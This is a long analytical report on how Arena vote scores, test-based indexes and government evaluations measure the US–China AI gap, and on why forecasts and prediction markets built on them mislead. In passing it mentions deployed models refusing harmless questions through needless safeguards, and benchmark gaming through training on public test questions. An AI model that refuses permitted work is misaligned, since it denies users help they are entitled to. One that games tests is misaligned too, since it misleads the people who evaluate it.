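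The figures for May 2023, February 2025 and March 2026 are from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. That edition gives no score for ChatGLM-6B, so the May 2023 gap is an estimate from its chart. The January 2024 figure is from the 2025 edition, as reported in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. The June 2025 figure is from Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of Arena's leaderboard. The October figures are from 杨 (2026), *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, and the rest are from IT之家's digests.

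The American model's lead initially fell from 300 points, which implies it would win about 85% of the votes, to 103 points, which implies 64%. Since early 2025 the gap has moved between 5 and 53 points with no clear trend, and the higher-rated model's expected share has stayed between 51% and 58%.

Google's models account for most of the recent widening. Between 6 September and 18 October, the best Chinese score fell by one point, while the best American score rose by 18 because Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The gap was already 37 points before Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in November. Without Google, the best American model on 22 November would have been Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,511, and the American lead would have been 23 points.

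Combining the two models' confidence intervals gives a rough range for each gap. The gap was 13 points on 2 August (1 to 25), 18 on 6 September (11 to 25) and 39 on 22 November (28 to 50). The increase from 13 to 18 could easily be chance, but the increase from 18 to 39 is too large for that.

Stanford HAI's chapter shows how hard it is to describe a very small gap. In different places, it says that DeepSeek-R1 "briefly matched" the top American model in February 2025, that it trailed by 5 points, and that DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. With a gap that small, a few hundred votes could make any of these true.

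### Why February 2025 went from 23 points to 5

The 2025 edition of the AI Index put the American lead for the same month at 23 points. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* lists the scores as 1,385 for the United States and 1,362 for China. The 2026 edition gives 1,405 and 1,400 for that month, so the American score rose by 20 points between editions and the Chinese score by 38.

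If Arena had only moved the zero point, both scores would have risen equally and the gap would still be 23, so something else must account for the other 18 points.

Style control is the most likely cause of the difference between the two editions. The 2026 edition used scores with Arena's style control on, while the 2025 edition may have used unadjusted scores, which were the board's usual scores at the time. If the leading American model wrote longer or more heavily formatted answers than DeepSeek-R1, the adjustment would have narrowed the gap.

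The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. The 2026 edition compares o1 with DeepSeek-R1, but the chart that The Decoder reproduces shows only countries, so the earlier American leader could have been a different model. If so, part of the revision comes from a change in which American model is compared.

Two editions could also have got different gaps if they took their February readings in different weeks. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so R1's February score rested on only a few weeks of votes and was still changing.

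Refitting, meaning recalculating old scores with newer votes or methods, is harder to judge. Arena has released every leaderboard it published, with dates, and later votes would not affect an edition that copied those leaderboards. But the 2026 edition's footnotes describe the whole series, back to May 2023, as style-controlled, and style control did not exist until 2024. Either the early scores were calculated later or they are not adjusted for style. The released history includes the text leaderboard with and without style control, so comparing the two versions for February 2025 would settle most of this.

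Because of the revision, comparing the 2025 edition's 103 points with the 2026 edition's 5 suggests that the lead shrank by 98 points in just over a year. Using only the 2025 edition's figures, it shrank by 80. The 18-point difference is almost half of the lead that Stanford HAI reported for March 2026.

### Why scores from different dates are not on one scale

The same model can have very different scores in different publications. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1,201 points on Chatbot Arena that year and has 1,322 in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition.

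If scores on two leaderboards differ only by a constant, the gaps between models are the same on both. In LMArena's sample ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-R1-0528 by 50 points. On the board that Cherry Studio copied in June 2025, Google's best entry leads DeepSeek's by 53 points, although scores on that board are about 350 points higher.

Anchoring Mixtral at 1,114 points gives the scale a fixed reference point, but it doesn't fix the size of a point. New opponents, prompts and methods, such as the 2025 reweighting, can all widen or narrow the score gaps between models.

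A small stretch of the scale can change a model's score a lot. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was 389 points above Mixtral. If changes in the votes had stretched all distances between models by 10%, its score would have risen by 39 points without any change in the model. That is as large as the whole American lead over China. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the best Chinese model would have grown by only 4 points. Gaps between strong models on one date are therefore much more trustworthy than rises in the top score over several years.

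There is some evidence that the top of the scale was steady during 2026. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both March and late November, even though Arena added a new source of votes in between. One model can't rule out drift elsewhere, but it suggests that the gaps in the 2026 rows of the table are broadly comparable. The gap of about 300 points in May 2023 is much less comparable with them because it came from a small site with few models and different prompts.

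Even on a steady scale, the 39-point gaps in March 2026 and November may not reflect the same difference in ability, because the mix of prompts changed between them.

### The same rule applied to labs

In early 2023, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. That 205-point gap implies that voters would choose OpenAI's model about 76% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, the gap between first and fourth place was roughly 97 points in the 2025 edition and 22 in March 2026.

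Under the best-model rule, a lab's score jumps when a new model arrives and barely moves in between. Meta is the clearest case. In March 2026 its best score was 1,335, which was 168 points behind Anthropic, and Stanford HAI remarked that its performance had flattened. Arena added Meta's Muse Spark on 9 April, so a forecast that extended the flat trend from March would have been badly wrong within weeks. Muse Spark had 1,488 points by August, and in late November Meta's Muse Wonder was 16 points behind the leader.

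The order of the leading labs changes just as fast. On 6 September, Anthropic's best model was 13 points ahead of Google's. On 22 November, Google's best model was 21 points ahead, although Anthropic's best score had changed by only one point.

Which labs are included can also affect the gap between countries. Stanford HAI's chart of selected companies shows Alibaba as the top Chinese lab, with 1,449 points, because it leaves out ByteDance, which makes Dola-Seed. Subtracting Alibaba's score from Anthropic's gives an American lead of 54 points, but the chart of countries in the same chapter gives 39.

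Another common summary compares the top model with the tenth. Scientific American, reporting on the 2025 edition, puts this gap at about 12% in early 2024 and 5% in early 2025. These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero. A lab that lists several similar models also narrows the gap without bringing any other lab closer to the frontier. On 22 November 2026, the tenth-ranked text model was 26 points, or 1.7%, behind the first, but six of the top ten models were Anthropic's, three were Google's and one was Meta's.

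### Closed and open-weight models

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones was 174 points in May 2023 (GPT-4 over Vicuna-13B). According to Stanford HAI, it was down to 7 points in August 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading open model. By March 2026 it was back up to 49 points (Claude Opus 4.6 over Z.ai's GLM-5).

DeepSeek-R1 was also an open-weight model, so its 5-point deficit in February 2025 was a gap between closed and open models too, slightly smaller than the one in August 2024. By June 2025, Google led DeepSeek's best open model by 53 points. Tunguz, an investor, describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up. The figures fit that description, but two near-ties in three years are weak evidence that there will be a third.

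Restricting the comparison to open models reverses the result between countries. *The ATOM Report* (2026) applied the best-model rule to the open models on Arena and found that China passed the United States in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3, then extended its lead through January 2026. This comparison is more useful than the overall one to a company that needs to run a model on its own machines. It doesn't show which country has the strongest model, because most of the top American models are closed.

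### Averages, direct votes and time lags

The highest score depends on a single model, so averaging a few top models should give a steadier gap. Arena uses the mean of the top five when it charts progress over time. The table compares three ways of calculating the American lead from the scores in IT之家's digests: the best model on each side, the mean of each side's top three models, and the mean of the best models from each side's top three labs.

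| Week ending | Best model | Top three models | Top three labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 July | 30 | 32 | – |
| 2 August | 13 | 20 | – |
| 6 September | 18 | 22 | 16 |
| 15 November | 39 | 34 | 30 |
| 22 November | 39 | 35 | 30 |

The first two weeks have no figure in the last column because the digests list too few labs. The best-model gap varies by 26 points, while the top-three gap varies by only 15. Qwen3.8-Max's high first score in August and Gemini 4 Carbon's in November had less effect on the top-three average.

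Averaging the top three models still rewards a lab for listing near-copies. In September, all three American entries in that average were Anthropic's. Averaging one model per lab avoids this, and it makes the American lead 9 points smaller in November than the best-model rule does. This average measures how strong a country's leading labs are as a group, so a country with one outstanding lab and several weak ones would score badly even if its best model were far ahead of everyone else's.

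Direct votes between two models are usually too scarce to measure a gap precisely, although they need no fitting and no third model can affect them. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes on 22 November. If it had met 100 opponents equally often, it would have faced Kimi K3 about 43 times, and a gap based on 43 votes has an interval of about ±100 points. The fitted scores are much more precise because they also use each model's battles against other models, and for unrelated models this adds almost no bias. Direct votes would be more useful for checking a close result if Arena ran a few thousand battles between the two leaders.

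The gap can also be measured in time, as the number of months the trailing side takes to reach a score the leading side has already reached. Epoch AI does this for American and Chinese models on its index of capabilities. On Arena's text board, no Chinese model in the 22 November digest had reached the 1,503 points of Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed in early February, so the lag was more than nine months. This looks much worse for China than a gap of 39 points because a small difference in points becomes a long delay when scores at the top barely rise. Anthropic's own newest model, Fable 5.2, had not passed 1,503 points either.

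## How arena gaps compare with gaps on other measures

In late November 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena's text board. On the Intelligence Index, a set of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models, the American lead was about 19 points. Arena's gap is between Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, while the index's is between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two measures also use different units, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly.

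### What the Intelligence Index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. A model's score is a weighted average of its results on nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

Many of the tests give the model a task and check the outcome. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model changes the code of a real open-source project and scores zero if it fails any essential check. In Terminal-Bench-Science, it does scientific research on a computer and has to pass every check. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office software tasks, gives no credit if the model breaks something it should have left alone, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology. Someone reading a chat answer usually can't see failures like these.

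The jobs also take much longer than a chat reply. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scored 65 points, the highest on the index, and averaged 44 minutes per task, which is longer than most Arena voters would wait.

The index still includes some preference judgments. In AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the score, models produce reports and spreadsheets for simulated business projects. AI judges check the work against a list of requirements and also compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and presentation. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into an Elo-style rating.

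Small test sets make the scores less precise than they look. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 and the physics test CritPt has 40. If these tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the error on a strong model's index score is about ±3 points, not counting any error from AA-Briefcase. Chance could explain Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but not a 19-point lead.

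Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, a wider gap than the one between the two countries. On Arena's text board, higher effort has raised the scores of models such as Opus 4.6 by only 7 or 8 points.

### Converting one gap into the other

Subtracting an Arena gap from an index gap is meaningless, because an Arena point is a small change in the odds of winning a vote, while an index point is a hundredth of the maximum score on a particular mix of tests.

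A rough conversion is possible with an assumption about voters. Suppose they always choose the model that solved the task, and split evenly when both or neither did. If A solves a share $p_A$ of tasks and B solves $p_B$, A's share of the votes is

$$s = 0.5 + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

A 39-point Arena lead means a vote share of 55.6%, so the leading model's success rate would be about 11 percentage points higher. A lead of 19 percentage points in success rate means a vote share of 59.5%, or an Arena lead of about 67 points. By this conversion, the American lead is larger on the tests than in the votes.

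The 67 is only an illustration, because index scores are not pure success rates and real voters miss errors and reward style. The index's tasks are also much harder than what most people ask a chatbot to do, and the size of a gap depends heavily on difficulty.

### A government scale built from test results

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) publishes a scale that looks like Arena's but does not use votes. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, and two were not public.

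The statistical model behind the scale resembles Bradley–Terry, except that each AI model competes against tasks instead of other AI models. A model with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta_j - \theta_i}}$$

CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. This is about the same as Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with an error of ±28.

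That 460-point gap is almost 12 times the 39-point American lead on Arena in March, but the two are compatible because a large capability gap can produce a small Arena lead when tasks are easy. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. On tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, and voters who cared only about correctness would put it about 160 Arena points ahead. On tasks that DeepSeek solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 has little room to do better, and the same voters would put it about 13 points ahead.

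The individual results show the same pattern:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths competition) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths competition) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
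| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek's hacking result is partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

Like any single score, CAISI's scale hides differences between fields. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which is 199 points above DeepSeek V4, yet DeepSeek did better on all three maths competitions and on FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, also beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience. If each AI system had a single ability, as the scale assumes, those reversals could happen only by chance, so the overall gap depends on which fields are tested. CAISI gives its five fields, including cybersecurity, equal weight, but a company that wants help with marketing would probably choose differently.

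CAISI also ranks the American models in a different order than Arena does. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points above Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, but in November Opus 4.6 was still in the top 15 on Arena's text board and no OpenAI model was.

### How far behind in months

CAISI also measures the gap in time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI says the best Chinese models tend to trail the best American ones by about that long.

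Epoch AI gets a similar answer from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data appear to end in December 2025.

Arena's lag of more than nine months looks consistent with these estimates, but much of it comes from the flat top of the text board. The three figures are probably this close by coincidence.

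Two organizations can agree on the size of a capability gap but differ on how many months it represents. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points since January 2026, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found the same gap between DeepSeek V4 and the frontier. Yet Epoch puts the lag at four months and CAISI at eight. The estimates can differ because Epoch averages over several models and dates, while CAISI measures one model against the release date of its nearest American equivalent.

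Among the leading American models, the gaps on Epoch AI's index are as small as those on Arena. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch AI's intervals for models from 2023 and 2024 are mostly 5 to 9 points wide, and if the newer ones are similar, a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The order also changes with the subject. Astra led in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

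### Long jobs and Arena's agent board

The Remote Labor Index is less like a chat vote than any of these tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In its November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

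The index counts only projects that meet a professional standard, so a near miss earns no credit. Judging whether a design or video is good enough still depends partly on taste. But the judge can compare the finished work with a professional's version, while an Arena voter usually has only two chat answers.

Arena's agent board scores longer jobs partly on how often users have to correct the model. Users make these corrections as they work, so they don't have to stop and grade anything. Corrections also track failure more closely than votes do, since people correct a model when it has done something wrong and seldom because its answer was short.

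Measures based on user behaviour can also mislead. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, and some give up instead, which could look like success. If people bring harder tasks to models they trust, the better models will receive more corrections, unless Arena assigns models at random.

Still, the agent board agrees with the tests about Anthropic's two newest models, and the text board doesn't:

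| Measure | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena text board | 1,502 | 1,507 |
| Arena agent board | 27.4% | 19.1% |
| Intelligence Index | 65 | 59 |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | about 21% |

Opus's 5-point lead on the text board is well within the margin of error, so it counts as a tie. If voters judged freelance projects only on whether they met the professional standard, Fable 5.2 would lead by about 70 Arena points.

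### Why rankings agree overall but not at the top

Arena scores and benchmarks usually rank a wide range of models in a similar order, as the 89.9% correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena suggests. The agreement is much weaker among the strongest models. In November, these five had a score on the Intelligence Index and a known position on the text board:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Text board |
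| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1,502 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1,527 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 1,507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | below the top 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1,520 |

The first, third and fourth index scores in that list come from Artificial Analysis' model page, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October launch of version 5. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, but five models are far too few to estimate a correlation. Even if the true correlation were fairly strong, this table could arise by chance.

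A low correlation at the top is what we should expect, though, even if the two measures agree well overall. Both respond to general ability, and each also responds to things the other ignores. Across the whole board, the differences in ability are huge and swamp everything else. Among the leaders, ability differs little and the rest decides the order. If the overall correlation is r, and the leaders' scores are spread only k times as widely as those of all models, the correlation among the leaders is roughly

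$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 k^2}}$$

| Leaders' spread as a share of the full spread (k) | Correlation among leaders if r = 0.95 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.15 |

On the November text board, the top ten models spanned 26 points, while Mixtral 8x7B, the anchor, was more than 400 points below the leader. The top ten therefore probably cover only 5–10% of the full range of scores. A correlation of 0.95 between arena scores and another measure across hundreds of models would be compatible with a correlation of 0.15 to 0.3 among the leading models.

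This also means a high overall correlation is weak evidence that Arena measures the gaps between frontier labs, though it does show that voters can tell a 2026 model from a 2023 one.

The remaining gaps at the top are partly noise and partly specialisation. In September, Google's best model was 13 points behind Anthropic's on the text board. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. Google seems to have been much better at chat than at the long tasks that dominated its index.

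### What happens when the tests change

Benchmarks have a history of revision that is at least as awkward as Arena's. Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in 2026, and the gap between a top American model and Moonshot's best one moved with it:

| Date | Version | American model | Best Moonshot model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 April | before 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
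| 16 June | 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 55 | Kimi K2.6, 43 | 12 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The first row is from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the second from its launch of version 4.1 (2026), and the third from its July update (2026). The score for 23 October is from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

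The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled between April and June, although neither model changed. Claude Fable 5 had taken first place a week before the June update, so Kimi K2.6 was even further behind the index's leader. In October the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12 in four days. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) correctly reported that Kimi was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53 at the time. On version 5 of the index, Astra had 57 and Argon 50, both ahead of Kimi.

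Kimi K3 had 57 points in July and was third overall. By October it had 44, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). The new tests explain the lower score, but probably not most of its early fall in rank, because Meta, Google and OpenAI all released strong models in the days before version 4.2 arrived in September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 59 on the old tests, but Google ranked below Moonshot on version 4.2, so the revision seems to have lowered Google's score more than Moonshot's.

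One explanation for the widening gap is benchmark gaming. Public test questions can end up in training data. Partly to prevent this, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index with private questions or held-out answers from 20% to 40% in September and to 60% in October. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit this explanation. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

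The version 5 scores fit it less well. About 7 of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come from two tests that aren't private. One is HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions (68% against 37%), and the other is Terminal-Bench-Science (59% against 34%), which was so new that labs had little time to train for it. Kimi had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%), which isn't private either. Without Kimi's results on the tests that version 5 dropped, it is hard to say how much familiar questions raised its earlier score.

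The other explanation is that scores on the old tests had reached a ceiling. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had nearly mastered it. For version 5, it dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 physics questions because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 16 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models could solve the 30 easy ones, the lead on the full set would be only 9 points. Like Arena's expert board, the harder set shows differences that easier questions had hidden, but it also widens the gap without any change in the models.

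Decisions about method can make a lab's position look better or worse on both arenas and test-based indexes. The AI Index's figure for February 2025 changed by 18 Arena points between editions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Intelligence Index changed by 9 points in less than a week. With the tests, though, anyone can see which results changed the total.

### What votes capture that tests miss

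Test designers have to guess what matters. The nine tests in the Intelligence Index contain about 5,200 tasks, and 4,000 of those are questions with short answers. People on Arena's text board have voted more than nine million times, on requests they wrote themselves. Many of these requests are vague or badly worded, and some have no correct answer. Being good at answering a confused question about a landlord adds little to a model's score on Terminal-Bench.

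The Intelligence Index is also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately with multiple-choice questions, which can show whether a model understands German, for example, but not whether it writes natural-sounding German. By early 2025, about half of Arena's prompts were in languages other than English.

Presentation is another example. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put Kimi K3 only 31 points behind Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase in July. The model came close on correctness and analysis but did worse on presentation. A test that checked only the facts would have missed that difference, which matters because someone has to read the report and may have to send it to a client.

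Arena votes also reflect the product people can use. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, CAISI evaluated American closed models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. That is the right choice for judging a security risk, but the public gets the version with safeguards, which may refuse a harmless question. On Arena, a model that refuses needlessly would normally lose the vote.

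## Forecasting a race between countries from arena scores

The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena's text board in March 2026. The lead had shrunk to 13 points by early August, and a forecast that extended this trend would have put China ahead by the autumn. But on 22 November the lead was 39 points again, and each country's best score had risen by 24 points since March.

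### Forecasts that rested on leaderboards

In July 2025, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng made one of the best-known forecasts, writing in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* that there was now a path for China to surpass the United States (Ng, 2025). He took the LMArena and Artificial Analysis leaderboards as evidence that the best closed models were American and the best open ones Chinese.

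The rest of the argument was about momentum. Chinese labs publish their models, undercut each other's prices and poach each other's staff, so know-how spreads faster among them than among secretive American companies. Huawei was trying to match a 72-chip Nvidia system by linking 384 weaker chips.

Ng gave no date, so the forecast can't strictly fail. The part about open models held up, since Chinese models kept their lead among them at least into early 2026. On the text board as a whole, the result depends on the starting point. The American lead has shrunk to 39 points from 53 in June 2025, the last reading before the letter, but it was 5 points in February 2025.

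Ng also argued that AI has no finish line and that a lead in it brings a proportionate advantage in growth and national power. If so, the size of the gap between countries matters more than the date when one overtakes the other.

In October 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual survey from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard in the next year, according to Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025). The full version named LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. A year later, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted the prediction as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web-development board in July.

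That grade is generous. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said the result must cover broad capability, not just a narrow task, and survive routine leaderboard updates. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, topped the web-development board in IT之家's 20 July digest. By 2 August it was second, 29 points behind Claude Opus 5. No Chinese model has come first in any of the text-board readings collected earlier, which run from 2023 to November 2026.

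The prediction came true as worded but not as explained. The State of AI Report graded five of its ten predictions that year "Partial", and that grade would have been fairer here too. The difference matters to the report's record because this was one of only two predictions it marked correct.

### How one reading spread through policy reports

Stanford HAI's statement in the 2026 AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed" was widely repeated, with some detail lost. The United Nations University repeated it and also wrote that Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all within 25 points of each other. That is true only of the four American labs. By Stanford HAI's figures, DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, which implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's model 61% of the time.

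Fudan University's summary of the same AI Index was more careful. It described a gap that had "narrowed significantly" and listed separate strengths for each country.

*Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), from the bank MUFG, discusses geopolitics in its account of Arena's top places, but warns that the score differences between first and tenth place are often statistically insignificant.

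Other analysts gave leaderboards less weight. Luong (2026) used the indexes from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Luong found a narrow American lead in capability but warned that the United States could lose the contest for users and technical standards. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the countries on seven dimensions, including energy, finance and military use, and found a meaningful but fragile American lead.

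By December, 祁 (2026) was asking *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). The top ten on the Intelligence Index no longer included a Chinese model, and the leader had 65 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47. 祁 acknowledges that part of that change came from new tests in October. The gap on Arena's text board had also widened, from 13 points in early August to 39 in November, but that only returned it to its March level.

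### Betting on first place

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 67 cents means traders put the chance at about 67%. In several of these markets, people bet on which company has the best AI model, and the company ranked first on Arena counts as the best.

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* shows $4.7 million in trades on the October 2025 question, and its *Which company has the best AI model end of February?* shows $22.5 million on the February 2026 question.

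The rules require a single winner even when the votes can't separate the leaders. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* breaks any remaining tie by alphabetical order, so Google would win a tie with xAI. The market pays the same for a one-point lead as for a 50-point lead.

Around the middle of 2026, Polymarket's odds of finishing the year in first place were 67% for Anthropic, 15% for Google, 11% for OpenAI, and about 1% each for DeepSeek and ByteDance. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* reported that traders "overwhelmingly" favoured Anthropic. In late September, Humphries (2026) asked in *Best AI Model Odds* whether Google could take first place in October. Google did, with Gemini 4 Argon, and by 29 November it led Anthropic by about 20 points. If Google still leads when the market settles on 31 December, Anthropic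 will lose despite having been the favourite. That wouldn't prove the odds wrong, since a 67% favourite should lose about a third of the time.

Traders on Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* bet on which companies would reach first place at any point before the end of the year. They put Google at 77%, and Google reached first place. The seven Chinese companies on the list had odds of 7% to 15% each, which add up to 70%, and none had reached first place by late November.

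Those long-shot prices contain little information, though. Nobody had traded on Alibaba, priced at 9%, and people had traded only $82 on Z.ai, at 11%. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral had similar odds. A price of around 9% seems to have meant only that a company was listed and had attracted hardly any bets.

First place depends heavily on release dates, and some people know those in advance. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, reported that a handful of accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. If insiders do trade, the betting odds forecast the leaderboard better, but the improvement comes from knowledge of release dates.

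Markets on test-based leaderboards have the same dependence. Kalshi, another exchange, runs one on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders in August put Anthropic near 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave it 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a coding version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not released, was most likely to change the outcome.

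### Testing a straight line

A simple forecast extends the past trend. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported an American lead of 103 points in January 2024 and 23 points in February 2025, a decline of about 6.2 points a month. At that rate, the two countries would be level 3.7 months later, around June 2025.

On 25 June 2025 the gap was 53 points. The table compares the straight line with two other simple rules that use the same readings.

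| Forecast from the first two readings | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | China ahead by 57 | China ahead by 106 |
| Gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion | US ahead by 5 | US ahead by 2 |
| No change from February 2025 | US ahead by 23 | US ahead by 23 |
| What happened | US ahead by 39 | US ahead by 39 |

The straight-line forecast was off by 96 points in March and 145 in November, while a forecast of no change was off by 16 both times. Using the revised February 2025 gap of 5 points makes the straight-line forecast worse, because it would have put parity in March 2025.

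Shorter trends fail in the same way. The gap fell from 30 points on 12 July 2026 to 13 on 2 August. Another three weeks at that pace would have put China ahead, but on 6 September the gap was 18.

The failures have a common cause. The gap is the difference between the two countries' top scores, which hardly move until somebody releases a better model. A Chinese release then narrows the gap within days, and an American one widens it.

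Suppose the best American and Chinese scores each rise by 24 points every four months, but the releases come two months apart. The gap might alternate between 40 points and 16, although neither side is gaining on the other. An analyst who measures the gap after an American release and again after the next Chinese one will see it closing fast. The real figures for March to November 2026 look much like this, with equal gains on both sides and a gap that ranged from 13 to 39 points.

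The State of AI Report described the distance to first place as about one release cycle, which looks optimistic on the November figures. To reach first place, a Chinese lab would need a model that scores 39 points higher than the best Chinese model so far. The largest rise in either country's best score between consecutive 2026 readings was 21 points, and Qwen3.8-Max later lost more than half of that gain.

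### Turning points into months

Policymakers often ask how many months behind China is. A quick answer divides the gap by the leader's rate of improvement:

$$\text{months behind} = \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{leader's gain in points per month}}$$

| Period used for the rate | Leader's gain | Points per month | 39 points in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 98 points in 13 months | 7.5 | 5 |
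| March to November 2026 | 24 points in 8 months | 3.0 | 13 |
| March to early September 2026 | 4 points in 6 months | 0.7 | nearly 60 |
| Early September to mid-October 2026 | 18 points in 6 weeks | 13 | 3 |

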